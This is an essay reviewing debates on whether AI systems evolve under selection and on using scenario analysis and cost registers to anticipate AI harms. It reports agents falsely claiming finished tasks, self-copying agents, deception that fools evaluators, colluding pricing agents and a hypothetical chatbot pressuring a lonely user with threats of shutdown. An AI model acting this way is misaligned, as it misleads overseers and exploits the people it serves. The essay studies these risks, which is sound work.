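Boudry and his fellow philosopher Simon Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine* that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions. They object that Hendrycks uses this minimal definition to show that natural selection applies, then draws conclusions that hold only when selection is blind. Poodles also meet Lewontin's conditions. Many dog breeds became gentle and obedient because people killed aggressive animals or stopped them from breeding, so selection worked against selfishness.

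Boudry and Friederich argue that domestication depends on who controls reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are, in their view, fully domesticated so far, because people decide which to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself with small changes. Companies also borrow ideas from one another and redesign systems in large leaps, which interrupts the slow build-up of inherited changes that classic natural selection needs.

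However, control of reproduction can be separate from choice of the winner. *Real-World Robot Evolution* sorts evolving robots by whether people take part in selection, in reproduction, in both or in neither. Other cases fit the same four categories.

| | People take part in selection | Selection without people |
|---|---|---|
| **People take part in reproduction** | Dog breeding; Devin | Robots that compete unaided but need people to assemble their offspring |
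| **Reproduction without people** | Spore.fun, through its traders | Tierra |

Spore.fun's traders wanted to make money, not to breed better agents, but their purchases decided which agents could reproduce. Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for breeding in which people favour certain animals without meaning to improve the stock. The developers who set the $500,000 rule knew that they were designing an evolutionary contest. Humans therefore acted as selectors at two levels, and neither group selected for docility.

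Boudry and Friederich also doubt that competition makes technology more dangerous. Flying and nuclear power both became safer over the decades despite it. Airlines lose customers after a disaster, and the security failures revealed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped bankrupt Pan Am. But flight safety is mainly a matter of user welfare, since an airline's customers are on board when the aircraft crashes and have every reason to care.

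Nuclear power is the better test of external costs, because a reactor accident can harm neighbours who buy no electricity from it. Customers' self-interest can't explain why operators protect those people, so regulation and liability must account for much of that protection. Boudry and Friederich's own conclusion depends on such pressures. They admit that AI is harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and even its makers don't fully understand how it works.

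Boudry answered the paper by Müller and colleagues in a letter to PNAS and a longer essay. He agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thinks they overstate how close it is. "Everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction," he writes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. He answers the point about hobbyists and rivals by saying that people with different aims will breed AI in different directions, as they did with dogs. Having many breeders could make it less likely that every line ends up with the same dangerous trait.

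Boudry doesn't expect control to last forever. He finds it plausible that some AI systems will eventually reproduce in the wild, through accident or malice, and he thinks self-replicating agents should probably be illegal. But he expects a long contest, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently.

### What breeders can't see

In their July 2026 reply, Müller and colleagues argue that breeding can go wrong even when people remain in control. As AI systems become more complex, people have to judge them by their outward behaviour, which biologists call the phenotype, and rare failures may never show up in a test.

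If a hypothetical system does something catastrophic once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 1 per cent chance of revealing it. If customers then give the system 100 million tasks, they can expect about 100 catastrophes. Testers can improve the odds by testing situations likely to cause trouble, but they have to think of those situations first.

Boudry and Friederich note that breeders improved crops for centuries without knowing about DNA, and that their experiments sometimes went wrong, as when potato varieties turned poisonous because a dormant gene became active again. They use this example to show that people have long managed technologies they didn't understand. But it also helps the other side, because it shows that a breeder can fully control reproduction and still produce something harmful. Someone who eats a poisonous potato will usually find out, and growers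 can then discard the variety. A fault that appears once in a million uses, or harms only strangers, is much harder to trace.

Deception makes outward behaviour even less reliable. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI that hides its selfishness to survive selection must already be selfish, so the argument is circular. This objection works against a story about scheming agents, but it has less force against Harris's mathematical model. In that model, deception spreads because it impresses the people who allocate computing power, and no program needs to want anything.

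Boudry also points out that laboratories retrain models that behave deceptively, and he cites an observation that newer models do better on tests of alignment (how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend). Both are evidence that developers select against bad behaviour. But alignment tests examine outward behaviour too, so better scores don't fully resolve an objection about failures that tests miss.

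Müller and colleagues base the rest of their case on the precautionary principle. The Rio Declaration of 1992 states that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Müller and colleagues go further, saying that when the collapse of society is possible, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst that experts consider possible. The principle is a good reason to act before there is proof, but it gives little help in choosing between measures, since the Rio wording covers only cost-effective ones and a worst-case rule sets no limit on cost.

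They add that experts in AI safety and in evolution have reached the same alarming intuition, citing Hendrycks's paper and their own. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had read Hendrycks and built on his argument. Two experiments they cite, in which AI systems copied themselves, give stronger support. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve, but say it could allow a move to the ecosystem setting.

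### Dogs bred to bite

Hendrycks, Boudry and Müller's group could agree, without settling their dispute, that when people control selection, the result reflects what those people want, which may be bad for others. Boudry and Friederich give the example of fighting dogs. Breeders selected some pit bull terriers and rottweilers for viciousness, at least towards other animals and people other than their guardian. They also mention the American Bully XL, which can be a serious danger to people, sometimes including its owner.

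These dogs are as domesticated as poodles, since people decide which ones mate. If buyers will pay more for a dog that frightens strangers, the breeder profits from aggression and the buyer gets what he wanted, but anyone the dog bites had no part in the sale. The philosophers conclude that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", and they say the same of an AI system that an army selects for lethality. They give no figures for injuries and don't separate the effects of breeding from those of training, but the example holds as long as breeders wanted aggression and got it.

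Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's line that "Man selects only for his own good". Darwin was contrasting breeders with nature, which he said selects for the good of the organism. A breeder's own good need not include the buyer's, and it includes a stranger's only if something makes the breeder care about the stranger.

Müller and colleagues warn that platforms may select AI for engagement, and Boudry agrees that this could do social harm. He compares it to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be as appealing and addictive as possible, and insists that the cause is people's pursuit of profit rather than blind evolution. The cause makes no difference to the person harmed, but it matters for the remedy. If a company chose the harmful trait, a fine, a lawsuit or a different measure of success may change its choice, but if copies are spreading with nobody in charge, there may be no one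 to fine.

### Evidence that would change minds

Boudry has said that in a truly Darwinian case, deceptive agents would have to outcompete honest ones over many generations, and the deception would have to be inherited and help them spread in the environment where selection takes place. One model that lies in a test would not persuade him, because he thinks language models mostly continue the kind of story they are given. A population of agents that paid its own way for a year, without an allowance or repairs, and became steadily harder to remove would be much stronger evidence, but neither Spore.fun nor OpenLife came close to this.

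It is harder to say what would reassure Müller and colleagues, since their appeal to precaution holds as long as some experts expect a catastrophe. Their factual prediction that controllability will fall as developers select for cognitive ability is easier to test. It would look wrong if several more generations of models became more capable and people could still correct and withdraw them as easily as before, including the copies that hobbyists modify. Researchers would need records of failures in everyday use, because tests before release miss the rare ones. They would also need an agreed way to tell the two settings apart, which Rana and Singh say regulators still lack.

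Hendrycks claims that agents with weaker constraints win in the market. Researchers could test this by comparing companies that sell similar agents under stricter and looser rules. If the stricter companies kept their customers, or the looser ones lost more in lawsuits and cancelled contracts than they gained, a central step in his argument would fail. If the looser companies grew faster even after paying for the harm that came to light, Boudry and Friederich would find it harder to rely on the airline example.

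Spore.fun offers an unusual chance to partly measure whose welfare the criteria serve. The blockchain records every trade, so a researcher could add up each wallet's gains and losses on each coin and compare the coins that reached $500,000 with those that failed. The result would be less precise because one trader can own many wallets. But if the agents that earned the right to reproduce had also left their buyers with the largest losses, fitness and welfare would covary negatively in that market, whether or not anyone calls the agents domesticated.

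## What scenario analysis brings to light

Spore.fun and OpenLife had 20 agents between them, and the published records cover only a few months of each. Some harms would become visible only with thousands of interacting agents or after several years. Researchers can look for these harms through scenario analysis, working through a few detailed, internally consistent futures without assigning them probabilities. They aim to identify who would gain, who would be harmed, and what people could start measuring now.

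### Building a scenario

*Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025), a review of 59 computing papers, reports that military planners were writing scenarios in the 1950s. Pierre Wack later developed a structured version at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, according to *Advancing a responsible future quantum internet* (2025). Methods vary widely, but most include some form of the five steps below.

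Scenario analysis begins with the forces that will shape the future in question. In *The Futures Toolkit*, the British government's guide for policymakers, participants chart each force by its importance and the certainty of its outcome. Policymakers should act now on important forces whose outcomes are certain, and use scenarios for important forces whose outcomes are uncertain.

For coding agents, two such forces might be who starts new copies of an agent and who pays when its code fails. Combining the two extremes of each force gives four scenarios.

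| | The agent's owner pays for failures | Other people pay for failures |
|---|---|---|
| **People start every copy** | Firms use agents cautiously | Cheap code floods other people's projects |
| **Agents start copies themselves** | Large bills lead owners to stop the agents | Agents multiply while outsiders bear the losses |

The number of possible futures grows quickly as more forces are considered. Britain's Government Office for Science used five forces in its first set of AI scenarios, which gave 32 combinations. The team removed the combinations that made no sense, and experts then voted to choose five scenarios from a shortlist of 13 (*AI Scenarios 2030*, 2026).

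The second step is to list what people already know, because every scenario has to start from the same present. In this example, one known fact is that projects merge some agent-written code without review. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* defends speculation about AI only within worlds that we can understand reasonably well from what we now know about the technology and society.

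Next, the researchers write each future as a chain of events in which each event leads to the next. *The Futures Toolkit* advises against giving an attractive name to the future they prefer.

They then record who gains and who pays at each point in the chain. In the bottom row of the table, agents start their own copies in both futures, but the agents spread much further when other people pay. An owner who receives the bill has a reason to stop them. This suggests that self-copying is less dangerous when its cost falls on someone who can end it, which would be easy to miss in an argument about self-copying alone.

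The last step is to choose signs that show which future is approaching. If maintainers spend more and more hours on review while people still launch nearly every agent, events are moving towards the top right of the table. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend tying plans to observable triggers of this kind, such as AI systems independently completing software projects that last several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research.

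### Forecasts, benchmarks and scenarios

A forecaster might give a 30 per cent chance that agents will write most of a country's banking software by 2028. Anyone can check the outcome in 2028 and, with enough such forecasts, whether events given a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time. A benchmark result, such as 80 bugs fixed out of 100, describes what an existing system did under fixed conditions.

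A scenario starts with an assumption, such as that agents write most banking software, and works out who would have to deal with a failure. It contains no probability to check or performance to measure. The Government Office for Science declines to say how likely each of its scenarios is.

Scenario analysis can still help someone who has to make a decision. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official who is told an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening learns little about whether her own actions would change that chance. They add that defence planners prepare for serious contingencies without first agreeing on the odds. Benchmarks have a different weakness as guides to the future. Leading ones often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems all score near the top.

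Some scenarios contain predictions. Barnett and colleagues use a common division of scenarios into predictive (what will happen?), explorative (what can happen?) and normative (how can we reach a particular target?). Ulrich's three scenarios, which concern software that evolves, are explorative.

### Lamarck, Remora and Mycelium

Ulrich argues that cloud platforms, open-source software and cryptocurrency incentives already supply the conditions for evolution. In his three narratives, populations of software amass computing budgets, shape emotional bonds and gain legal leverage without reaching general intelligence. *Lamarck* is about coding agents that modify themselves, *Remora* about companion chatbots that seek resources, and *Mycelium* about trading bots housed in a company.

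Those descriptions come from Ulrich, as do the broad harms he fears. The signals, selectors and bearers in the table, and the chains of events that follow it, are inferences from his descriptions and from evidence on similar systems.

| Scenario | Likely signal | Likely selector | Who might pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamarck | Tests passed, changes merged | The agent's own testing program, then maintainers | The agent's owner, maintainers, people who depend on the software |
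| Remora | Payments and engagement | Users, and the platform that promotes the bots | Users and their families |
| Mycelium | Trading profit | The company's software, and its investors | Creditors, other users of the same market |

A coding agent that rewrites its own tools and hands them to its next version passes on what it has acquired, much as Jean-Baptiste Lamarck thought animals pass on traits they acquire during life. Suppose one version makes 20 attempts at every task and submits the best. It passes more tests than a version that makes a single attempt, so the testing program keeps it and other developers copy its configuration. Each task now uses about 20 times as much computing, even though one attempt would have been enough for most tasks. People control the copying at first, which makes this a breeder setting. If the agent begins to release its own versions, the setting becomes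 an ecosystem, where Müller and colleagues expect cheating and manipulation even from very simple programs.

In one scenario, a companion chatbot might pay for its own computing out of users' gifts and tell a lonely man that it will be switched off on Friday unless he contributes. If this message brings in gifts, bots instructed to use it will run longer than bots that aren't. In the experiment with companion chatbots, hinting that they had more to say kept users longer than pleading did, so the bots that last might sound more intriguing than needy. The man loses money and time, and his family may end up paying his debts.

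The company in this scenario is a decentralised autonomous organisation, which means its rules run as software on a blockchain. It is registered as a limited liability company, as the US state of Wyoming has allowed since 2021. If the software gives more capital to whichever bots earned most last month, bots that take large hidden risks will look best in most months and control most of the money when a bad month comes. If the company then owes more than it owns, its members generally lose only what they put in, and its creditors bear the rest of the loss. The members can set up another company with the same bots.

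Ulrich claims that none of this needs general intelligence, whereas the government groups its scenarios by whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates. The government acknowledges in its report that the driving forces behind its scenarios don't explicitly focus on effects on society, such as loneliness. But in its slowest future, "Slow Burn", many young people depend on AI companions for friendship, therapy and romance. The writers chose to include this, so it isn't evidence that it will happen, but it suggests policymakers needn't wait for better models before they look at companions.

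### Fully booked restaurants with empty tables

In Ulrich's scenarios, the software itself does something people would object to. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which all the machines do their jobs well.

In one scenario, three competing AI booking systems in San Francisco try to get their users as many confirmed seats as possible on a Friday evening in 2027. They learn to make bookings that nobody intends to use. The restaurants' own AI systems respond by overbooking, while pricing programs raise prices because demand looks high. Hundreds of people can't get dinner, although restaurants listed as fully booked have empty tables.

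The measure that decides which booking systems spread is the number of confirmed seats. Trivedi and colleagues don't discuss who selects the systems, but diners presumably choose the one that most often finds them a table. The transaction between a diner and his booking service doesn't include the restaurant left with an empty table, its waiters, who lose tips, or anyone who tries to book by telephone.

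In an example with invented numbers that shows how the harm can arise, a neighbourhood has 100 restaurant tables, and three booking agents each serve 30 parties. If one agent books a second table for ten of its parties, the 90 parties hold all 100 tables, and ten stay empty even though everyone eats.

If all three agents do this and the 30 parties with two bookings reserve first, those parties hold 60 tables, which leaves 40 for the other 60 parties. Twenty parties go without dinner while 30 tables stand empty. A developer who tested any one of these agents alone would find no harm, because the first ten duplicate bookings use up spare tables and each later one leaves a party without a table.

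Overbooking could solve the problem if restaurants guessed correctly. With 120 bookings for 100 tables, and duplicates spread evenly between restaurants, all 90 parties could eat. But a confirmed booking would no longer guarantee a table, and the agents might respond by holding three bookings at once.

Restaurants could also refuse agents whose parties often fail to appear, or charge a deposit. Trivedi and colleagues argue that competition weeds out uncooperative systems only if there are repeated dealings with identifiable partners, some form of reputation or punishment, and enough time for these to work before the damage builds up. A neighbourhood's restaurants meet those conditions better than an anonymous online market does, so the problem might last only a few weekends.

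The general mechanism has better support than the dinner story. In experimental markets that Trivedi and colleagues cite, pricing agents built on language models settled on prices above the competitive level, though nobody had told them to collude. On cryptocurrency exchanges, trading bots have bid against one another to get their transactions processed ahead of others'. Trivedi and colleagues also mention the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading contributed to a sudden collapse in American share prices.

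### Interactions, thresholds and delay

Trivedi and colleagues describe an evaluation as a set of test situations plus a scoring rule. They call it static if the situations stay the same whatever the system does. A developer who tests a booking agent on last year's records is running a static evaluation, because the restaurants in those records can't respond. The difference this makes is:

gap = expected score on past data − expected score in use

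Based on past data, double-booking would have seated every party in the example above. When all three agents double-book, only 70 of the 90 parties (78 per cent) get a table, a gap of 22 percentage points. Trivedi and colleagues argue that this gap can widen as systems improve, because a system that exploits a pattern more aggressively gives others a stronger reason to change their behaviour.

The argument applies only where others respond. A bug in a Python project doesn't change because an agent is good at fixing bugs, and Trivedi and colleagues expect ordinary methods to keep working in narrow domains. But the project's maintainers do respond, and may limit submissions, as curl did, or stop reading them carefully.

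A small interaction can also push a whole market from one stable arrangement to another. If most diners use agents, restaurants may stop answering the telephone, and diners who prefer to call will no longer be able to. Removing the agents later wouldn't bring the old system back, because restaurants would have to hire people to answer calls that few customers still make. Trivedi and colleagues measure the risk of such a change as people's welfare under the old arrangement minus their welfare under the new one. A test of one evening's bookings would record neither the change nor the difference in welfare.

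Other costs take years to appear. Trivedi and colleagues imagine hospitals where AI systems read scans alongside radiologists. Junior doctors learn from the AI's annotations, while senior ones get less practice working alone and catch fewer of the errors the AI misses. The AI then learns from cases where doctors confirmed its suggestions. Tests of doctors and AI working together might give excellent results for years, until the AI fails on a new kind of scan and nobody notices.

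They cite no study that observed that whole sequence in a hospital, but they do cite research in which habitual users of satellite navigation formed weaker mental maps than people who found their own way. Losing that skill may not matter much to someone whose phone nearly always works, but a doctor's lost skill at reading scans would matter more to a patient whose scan the AI had misread.

Trivedi and colleagues call for *dynamic evaluation*, in which the other participants in a test learn and respond to the system being tested. This has four requirements. The participants would have to adapt strategically, the designers would have to decide how far each participant anticipates the others and specify which stable outcome the test is meant to measure, and results would have to be comparable between runs. Trivedi and colleagues think no current method meets all four, though some simulations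 with many agents come closer than a fixed benchmark.

Scenarios can help researchers design such tests, because a researcher who has written the restaurant story knows to include the restaurants. Scenarios also take little time and few people to produce. *The Futures Toolkit* recommends at least eight to 12 people for a workshop of four or five hours, plus time to write up the results.

### A cost register for Lamarck

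A *cost register* lists a scenario's costs so that people can check them. The one below follows a variant of Lamarck in which companies let coding agents improve themselves and keep the versions that get the most code merged. The last column separates what researchers have observed from what appears only in the story.

| Cost | Who bears it | Do common benchmarks record it? | Measurable indicator | Support so far |
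|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing wasted on runaway tasks | The agent's owner, or the victim if someone stole the account | Partly, as cost per task | Spending on work nobody requested | Seen in trials |
| Reviewing changes that projects reject | Volunteer maintainers | No | Review hours per accepted change | Seen in real projects |
| Repairing merged code | Whoever maintains it | No | Share of changes repaired within 30 days | Seen, but the excess is small |
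| Theft through one flaw copied into many products | The products' customers | No | Number of products with the same flaw | Parts of the chain seen |
| Engineers losing practice | Employers, then their customers | No | Time to fix a fault without an agent | Analogies only |
| Outages when self-copying agents fill shared computers | Other customers of the cloud company | No | Share of computing for which no person is responsible | Story only |

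There are direct observations for the first row. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) documents 11 cases of agents going wrong in realistic conditions, including uncontrolled use of resources. Several agents also reported that they had finished a task when they hadn't. Case studies like these show that a failure can happen, but not how often it does.

When an AI agent's computing use runs out of control, its user normally pays for it and can switch the agent off. The cost becomes external when the agent runs on somebody else's account. Tech Policy Press' *The Governance Gap That Moltbook Reveals and OpenAI Just Made Urgent* reports that the security company Wiz found 1.5 million exposed keys at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Such keys give programs access to online services, and someone who copies the key to a paid service can use it at the owner's expense.

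The evidence on review and repairs comes from curl and other ordinary software projects. People launched most of the agents, and nothing suggests that the agents were rewriting themselves. The evidence therefore supports the costs in the register, but not Ulrich's idea that evolving software will cause them. A maintainer would want both figures collected even if the Lamarck scenario never happens.

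Researchers have found more security weaknesses in agents' contributions than in people's, and Shapira and colleagues saw unsafe practices pass from one agent to another. In the fourth row's scenario, successful agents also carry the same flaw into many products, and thieves then find it. A security test of a single change could catch the flaw but wouldn't show how many companies had copied it. That number matters because one discovery would let thieves into all those companies at once.

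The evidence on navigation is only suggestive for the fifth row, because programming is a different skill and engineers who supervise agents may learn other useful things. An employer could test directly whether its engineers are getting slower by turning the agents off for a day every few months and timing how long the engineers take to fix a known fault. Slower engineers would do the company very little harm if agents were always available and could repair their own mistakes.

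Barnett and colleagues quote a warning that scenarios are "always selective and political". The same is true of a register, because somebody has to decide which rows to include. A cloud company's staff might never think of volunteers' review time, but curl's maintainers would probably list it first. Some of the computing researchers in Barnett and colleagues' review used scenarios to bring in people whom designers seldom consult. A register especially needs these outsiders because they know best which costs have reached them.

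The outages in the last row come closest to Ulrich's fear that evolving software could drain computing resources. Higher prices for computing would mostly be a transfer, but outages would be a real loss. So far there is no sign that self-copying agents have caused any. Cloud companies could look for early signs by recording whether a person or a program ordered each new machine. Programs already order extra machines whenever a website gets busy, so the record would also have to name the person responsible for the program.

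## How far scenario analysis can be trusted

Two rows in the cost register for Lamarck, on engineers losing practice and on outages, are not based on direct observations. Reading about those costs may prepare people for them, or may only make people believe they will occur. Researchers have tested how scenarios affect people's judgement since the early 1990s, and a few forecasters have now compared AI scenarios with later events.

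### Scenarios and confidence

Consultants often recommend scenarios to reduce overconfidence, but the first experiments produced conflicting results. In *Multiple Scenario Development*, Schoemaker (1993) had business students forecast figures such as a profit margin or market share and give a range around each forecast. After using scenarios they gave wider ranges, meaning they were less sure. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) had psychology undergraduates forecast figures such as world population and Chicago's murder rate 50 years ahead, and those who read scenarios were more confident than a control group. Schoemaker had no control group, but his students probably knew more about what they were forecasting.

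In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) studied working experts instead of students. They ran three one-day workshops for American transport agencies, which had invited shippers, carriers and planners to advise them on the next 30 years. In the first two workshops, each expert judged about 15 possible investments, such as highways and rail lines, and said how confident they were. The experts then spent the morning on one scenario and the afternoon comparing the results from three or four.

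At the second workshop, held at an ocean port, the scenarios led experts to change 69.5 per cent of their judgements, but their average confidence rose only from 81.1 to 81.4 per cent.

The third workshop produced a more useful result. Its 27 experts chose how to fund 13 kinds of infrastructure, and the share of choices for the least flexible option, which was to commit money to specific projects, fell from 65 to 50 per cent. A planner who can't tell which AI costs will arise would want that kind of shift. But the workshops had no control group, so a day's discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. The statistical test also treated the experts' 351 answers as independent, which may make the result look stronger than it is.

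### Why a detailed story seems likely

Each detail that a writer adds makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true. Take two events, with invented odds:

- Thieves steal a large bank's customer records next year: 10%.
- They steal them through a flaw in agent-written code: 10% × 30% = 3%.

The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it is one of the ways the first can happen. People often rank it higher because it includes a cause, a mistake the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the *conjunction fallacy*. This matters for scenarios because they are chains of events. If a chain has five steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a 33 per cent chance of happening.

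Schoemaker knew about the fallacy and thought planners could exploit it. People are too sure that the future will resemble their plans. An unduly persuasive story about a different future makes them less sure, but it is hard to know when their confidence has fallen far enough.

Imagining scenarios can lead experts to overestimate how likely they are. In an exercise described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked political experts to imagine various futures for Canada, including its break-up, and for the Japanese economy. According to *Mind Wide Open*, a blog post on the book, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100 per cent beforehand. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 per cent. Dividing every figure by 1.58 would restore the total, turning a 30 per cent chance into 19 per cent, but it wouldn't fully solve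 the problem, because the experts had also given higher probabilities to events that never happened.

The experts who erred most were open-minded specialists in the subject, although open-minded experts generally forecast better than dogmatic ones. Perhaps specialists know enough to construct a plausible path to any outcome more easily. If so, AI researchers' expertise would not protect them from the same error when they read about Lamarck.

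Some of this seems correctable. Volunteers in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence agency from 2011 to 2015 received less than an hour of training a year. Some learned to develop scenarios and to check that the odds of all the options added up to 100 per cent. *Better forecasting* describes the training, which also included a course in probability, as a rare case in which teaching people about their biases improved their decisions.

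### The author chooses the story

A scenario's author can choose its outcome, and readers tend to be swayed by it. Phadnis and colleagues tested this at the port by questioning experts after the morning session, when each had worked on only one scenario. When experts changed their minds about an investment that their group had found useful in its scenario, 63 per cent of the changes were in the investment's favour, compared with 47 per cent of changes overall. The comparison is partly circular, because the same experts had voted on which investments were useful. Still, an official who reads only one scenario should expect it to make her more favourable to whatever does well in it.

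Sometimes written instructions determine how a scenario ends. For *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), researchers had a language model write stories about AI's effects on the news in 2029. The instructions required each story to depict harm and ruled out "any possible resolutions". Those rules make sense if the next step is to test remedies, but a reader who hasn't seen them could mistake the unhappy ending for a finding.

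Two remedies are to publish the instructions and to ask other people to write the scenarios. Only three of the 59 computing papers that Barnett and colleagues reviewed relied on their authors alone to write and evaluate the scenarios.

### What other writers notice

For *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) asked EU residents to write short stories about how generative AI could harm the news within five years. They received 156 stories, discarded 20 as off topic and 17 as probably machine-written, and analysed the remaining 119. The writers were 35 news consumers, 41 content creators (such as journalists and copywriters) and 43 IT workers.

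Each group noticed different things. Consumers wrote most about wellbeing, including addiction and online harassment, while technology workers were the only group to write often about hackers breaking into newsrooms. The stories also described moral pressure on people who work in the industry, a type of harm that the researchers had not found in earlier expert assessments. In one story, a journalist knows that the AI is unreliable but is tempted to use it because checking the facts himself takes longer.

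None of the 119 stories mentioned the environmental costs of AI, which several expert lists include. The instructions had directed the writers' attention to the news, so they may have known about these costs and left them out. Still, the omission suggests that asking the public is a poor way to find external costs that arise far from where people use AI.

For *My Future with My Chatbot* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2024), 106 Americans wrote stories about a future with personal chatbots, and they could make that future as good or as bad as they liked. Some stories described several kinds of effect.

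| Effects on | Stories with good effects | Stories with bad effects |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 47 (44%) | 40 (38%) |
| Society | 5 (5%) | 26 (25%) |

The writers expected chatbots to help individuals about as often as to harm them, but they saw little benefit for society. Kieslich and colleagues point out that people will therefore want to use the technology for their own benefit, while it is unclear who will pay to deal with the harm to everyone else. Some writers may only have been repeating what they had read about unemployment and fake news.

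The stories also raised questions that earlier assessments had mostly left out, such as which skills should stay human. One writer thought that chatbots would lead people to abandon religion, and another foresaw a falling birth rate. A single mention doesn't show how likely an outcome is, but it can help researchers decide whom to ask next. Kieslich and colleagues, for example, suggest talking to faith groups.

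Lay people also miss problems when they read scenarios. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) showed 960 Americans scenarios drawn from a set of 24 about a fictional chatbot, most of them in everyday settings. Participants readily recognised faults in the chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often missed problems that began earlier, such as how the developer had collected its data. The researchers left out one known type of failure, heavy use of resources, because it seldom shows up in a single conversation, which is also why benchmarks omit many external costs.

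A survey can handle only so many stories, so Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, automated part of the process. Lay people had proposed 31 measures against political manipulation, which can be combined in about two billion ways. A language model rewrote three stories as if a given combination were in force, and a model adjusted to match lay people's ratings scored the old and new versions:

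benefit = 0.65 × fall in severity + 0.35 × fall in number of people affected

Severity and the number affected are both rated from 1 to 5. If severity falls from 4 to 3 and the number affected from 4 to 2, the benefit is 0.65 + 0.70 = 1.35. The method then subtracts points for cost and adds points for public support. The researchers say the result concerns *perceived* harm, not harm prevented. It estimates how much less alarming readers would find the second story, which could help a government choose what to study first.

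### Checking scenarios against events

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, contained enough dates and figures for its authors to grade it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, while most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule.

In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified reached 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5 per cent. Faulty tasks that OpenAI later found in the benchmark may explain part of the gap. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

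The overall grade depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category first. A simple average of all the predictions gives 75 per cent, and the median is 84 per cent. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, but they published the individual results, and an outside group, FutureSearch, has reached a similar view. Its forecasters had found the scenario far-fetched, but a year later FutureSearch wrote that many of the scenario's predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality.

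These grades cover only the early part of the story, and they test *AI 2027* as a forecast. A scenario written to find hidden costs should be judged differently, by how many of its listed costs occur and how many others it misses. Suppose a register lists 20 costs, and 12 costs later occur, eight of which were on the list. The register included two-thirds of the costs that occurred, but 60 per cent of the costs it listed did not occur. That could be a good result for a list meant to guide what people measure.

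*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to such a test, though it studies lists of risks instead of stories. It compares risks named by developers and by researchers with 869 incidents in a public database, most of them taken from news reports.

| Type of harm | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as fraud | 4% | 17% | 22% |
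| Economic, social and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Both groups gave too little attention to fraud and other deliberate misuse, and developers hardly mentioned it. Each figure is a share of a list, and researchers can write at length about a type of harm without predicting that it will be common, so the second row doesn't show that they worry too much about society.

News reports also capture some harms much better than others. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 reported incidents involving children, warns that such records are more likely to include sudden events, or events that can lead to lawsuits, than slow or private harm. A teenager who gradually stops seeing friends won't appear in an incident database. The available records can therefore test scenarios about fraud fairly well, but they are poorly suited to testing scenarios like Remora,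 whose costs would build up over years.

### A cost can always be imagined

A critic of any technology can keep adding possible costs to a register, and nobody can disprove a cost that hasn't happened yet. If regulators acted on every entry, they would block useful products because of speculative harms.

One safeguard is to require a measurable indicator for each row, as the Lamarck register does. For example, if engineers who work with agents are no slower without them after several years, the row for that harm should be removed. Another safeguard is to tie imagined harms to real ones. *RiskLens* (2026) describes Farsight, a tool that shows developers reports of incidents involving products similar to the one they are designing. This limits speculation, though it favours harms that somebody has already reported.

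Neither safeguard makes up for the benefits that a list of costs leaves out. The Lamarck register has no row for software faults that agents would fix, so readers can't use it to judge whether the agents are worth having. Whoever lists the costs should put the same effort into imagining the benefits and give them indicators too.

### Stress tests

Bank supervisors write the scenarios for stress tests themselves, so that banks can't choose self-serving ones. In the European Union, the authorities describe a severe recession, with figures for unemployment, growth and property prices. Each large bank calculates what it would lose, and supervisors challenge the result. In the United States, the Federal Reserve calculates the losses itself from the banks' data, and uses the results to help set how much capital each bank must hold. The Bank of England tried a milder version for climate change in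 2021. It gave large banks and insurers three 30-year scenarios and asked for their losses, but said it would not use the answers to set capital requirements.

A regulator could do something similar with coding agents. It might tell every company that sells them to assume that thieves have found a flaw its agent writes into customers' code, then ask how many customers would be exposed and how long it would take to warn them. Because every company would answer the same questions, the regulator could add up the replies and might discover that hundreds of banks depend on one model, which no seller could see from its own records.

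A test still covers only the scenario the authority chose. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed the European test in July 2011 and needed a government rescue in October. The scenario had not included a default by a euro-area government, and Dexia held a lot of southern European government debt. Banks also have decades of data on how borrowers behave in a recession, whereas a company selling AI agents would have to guess much of its answer.

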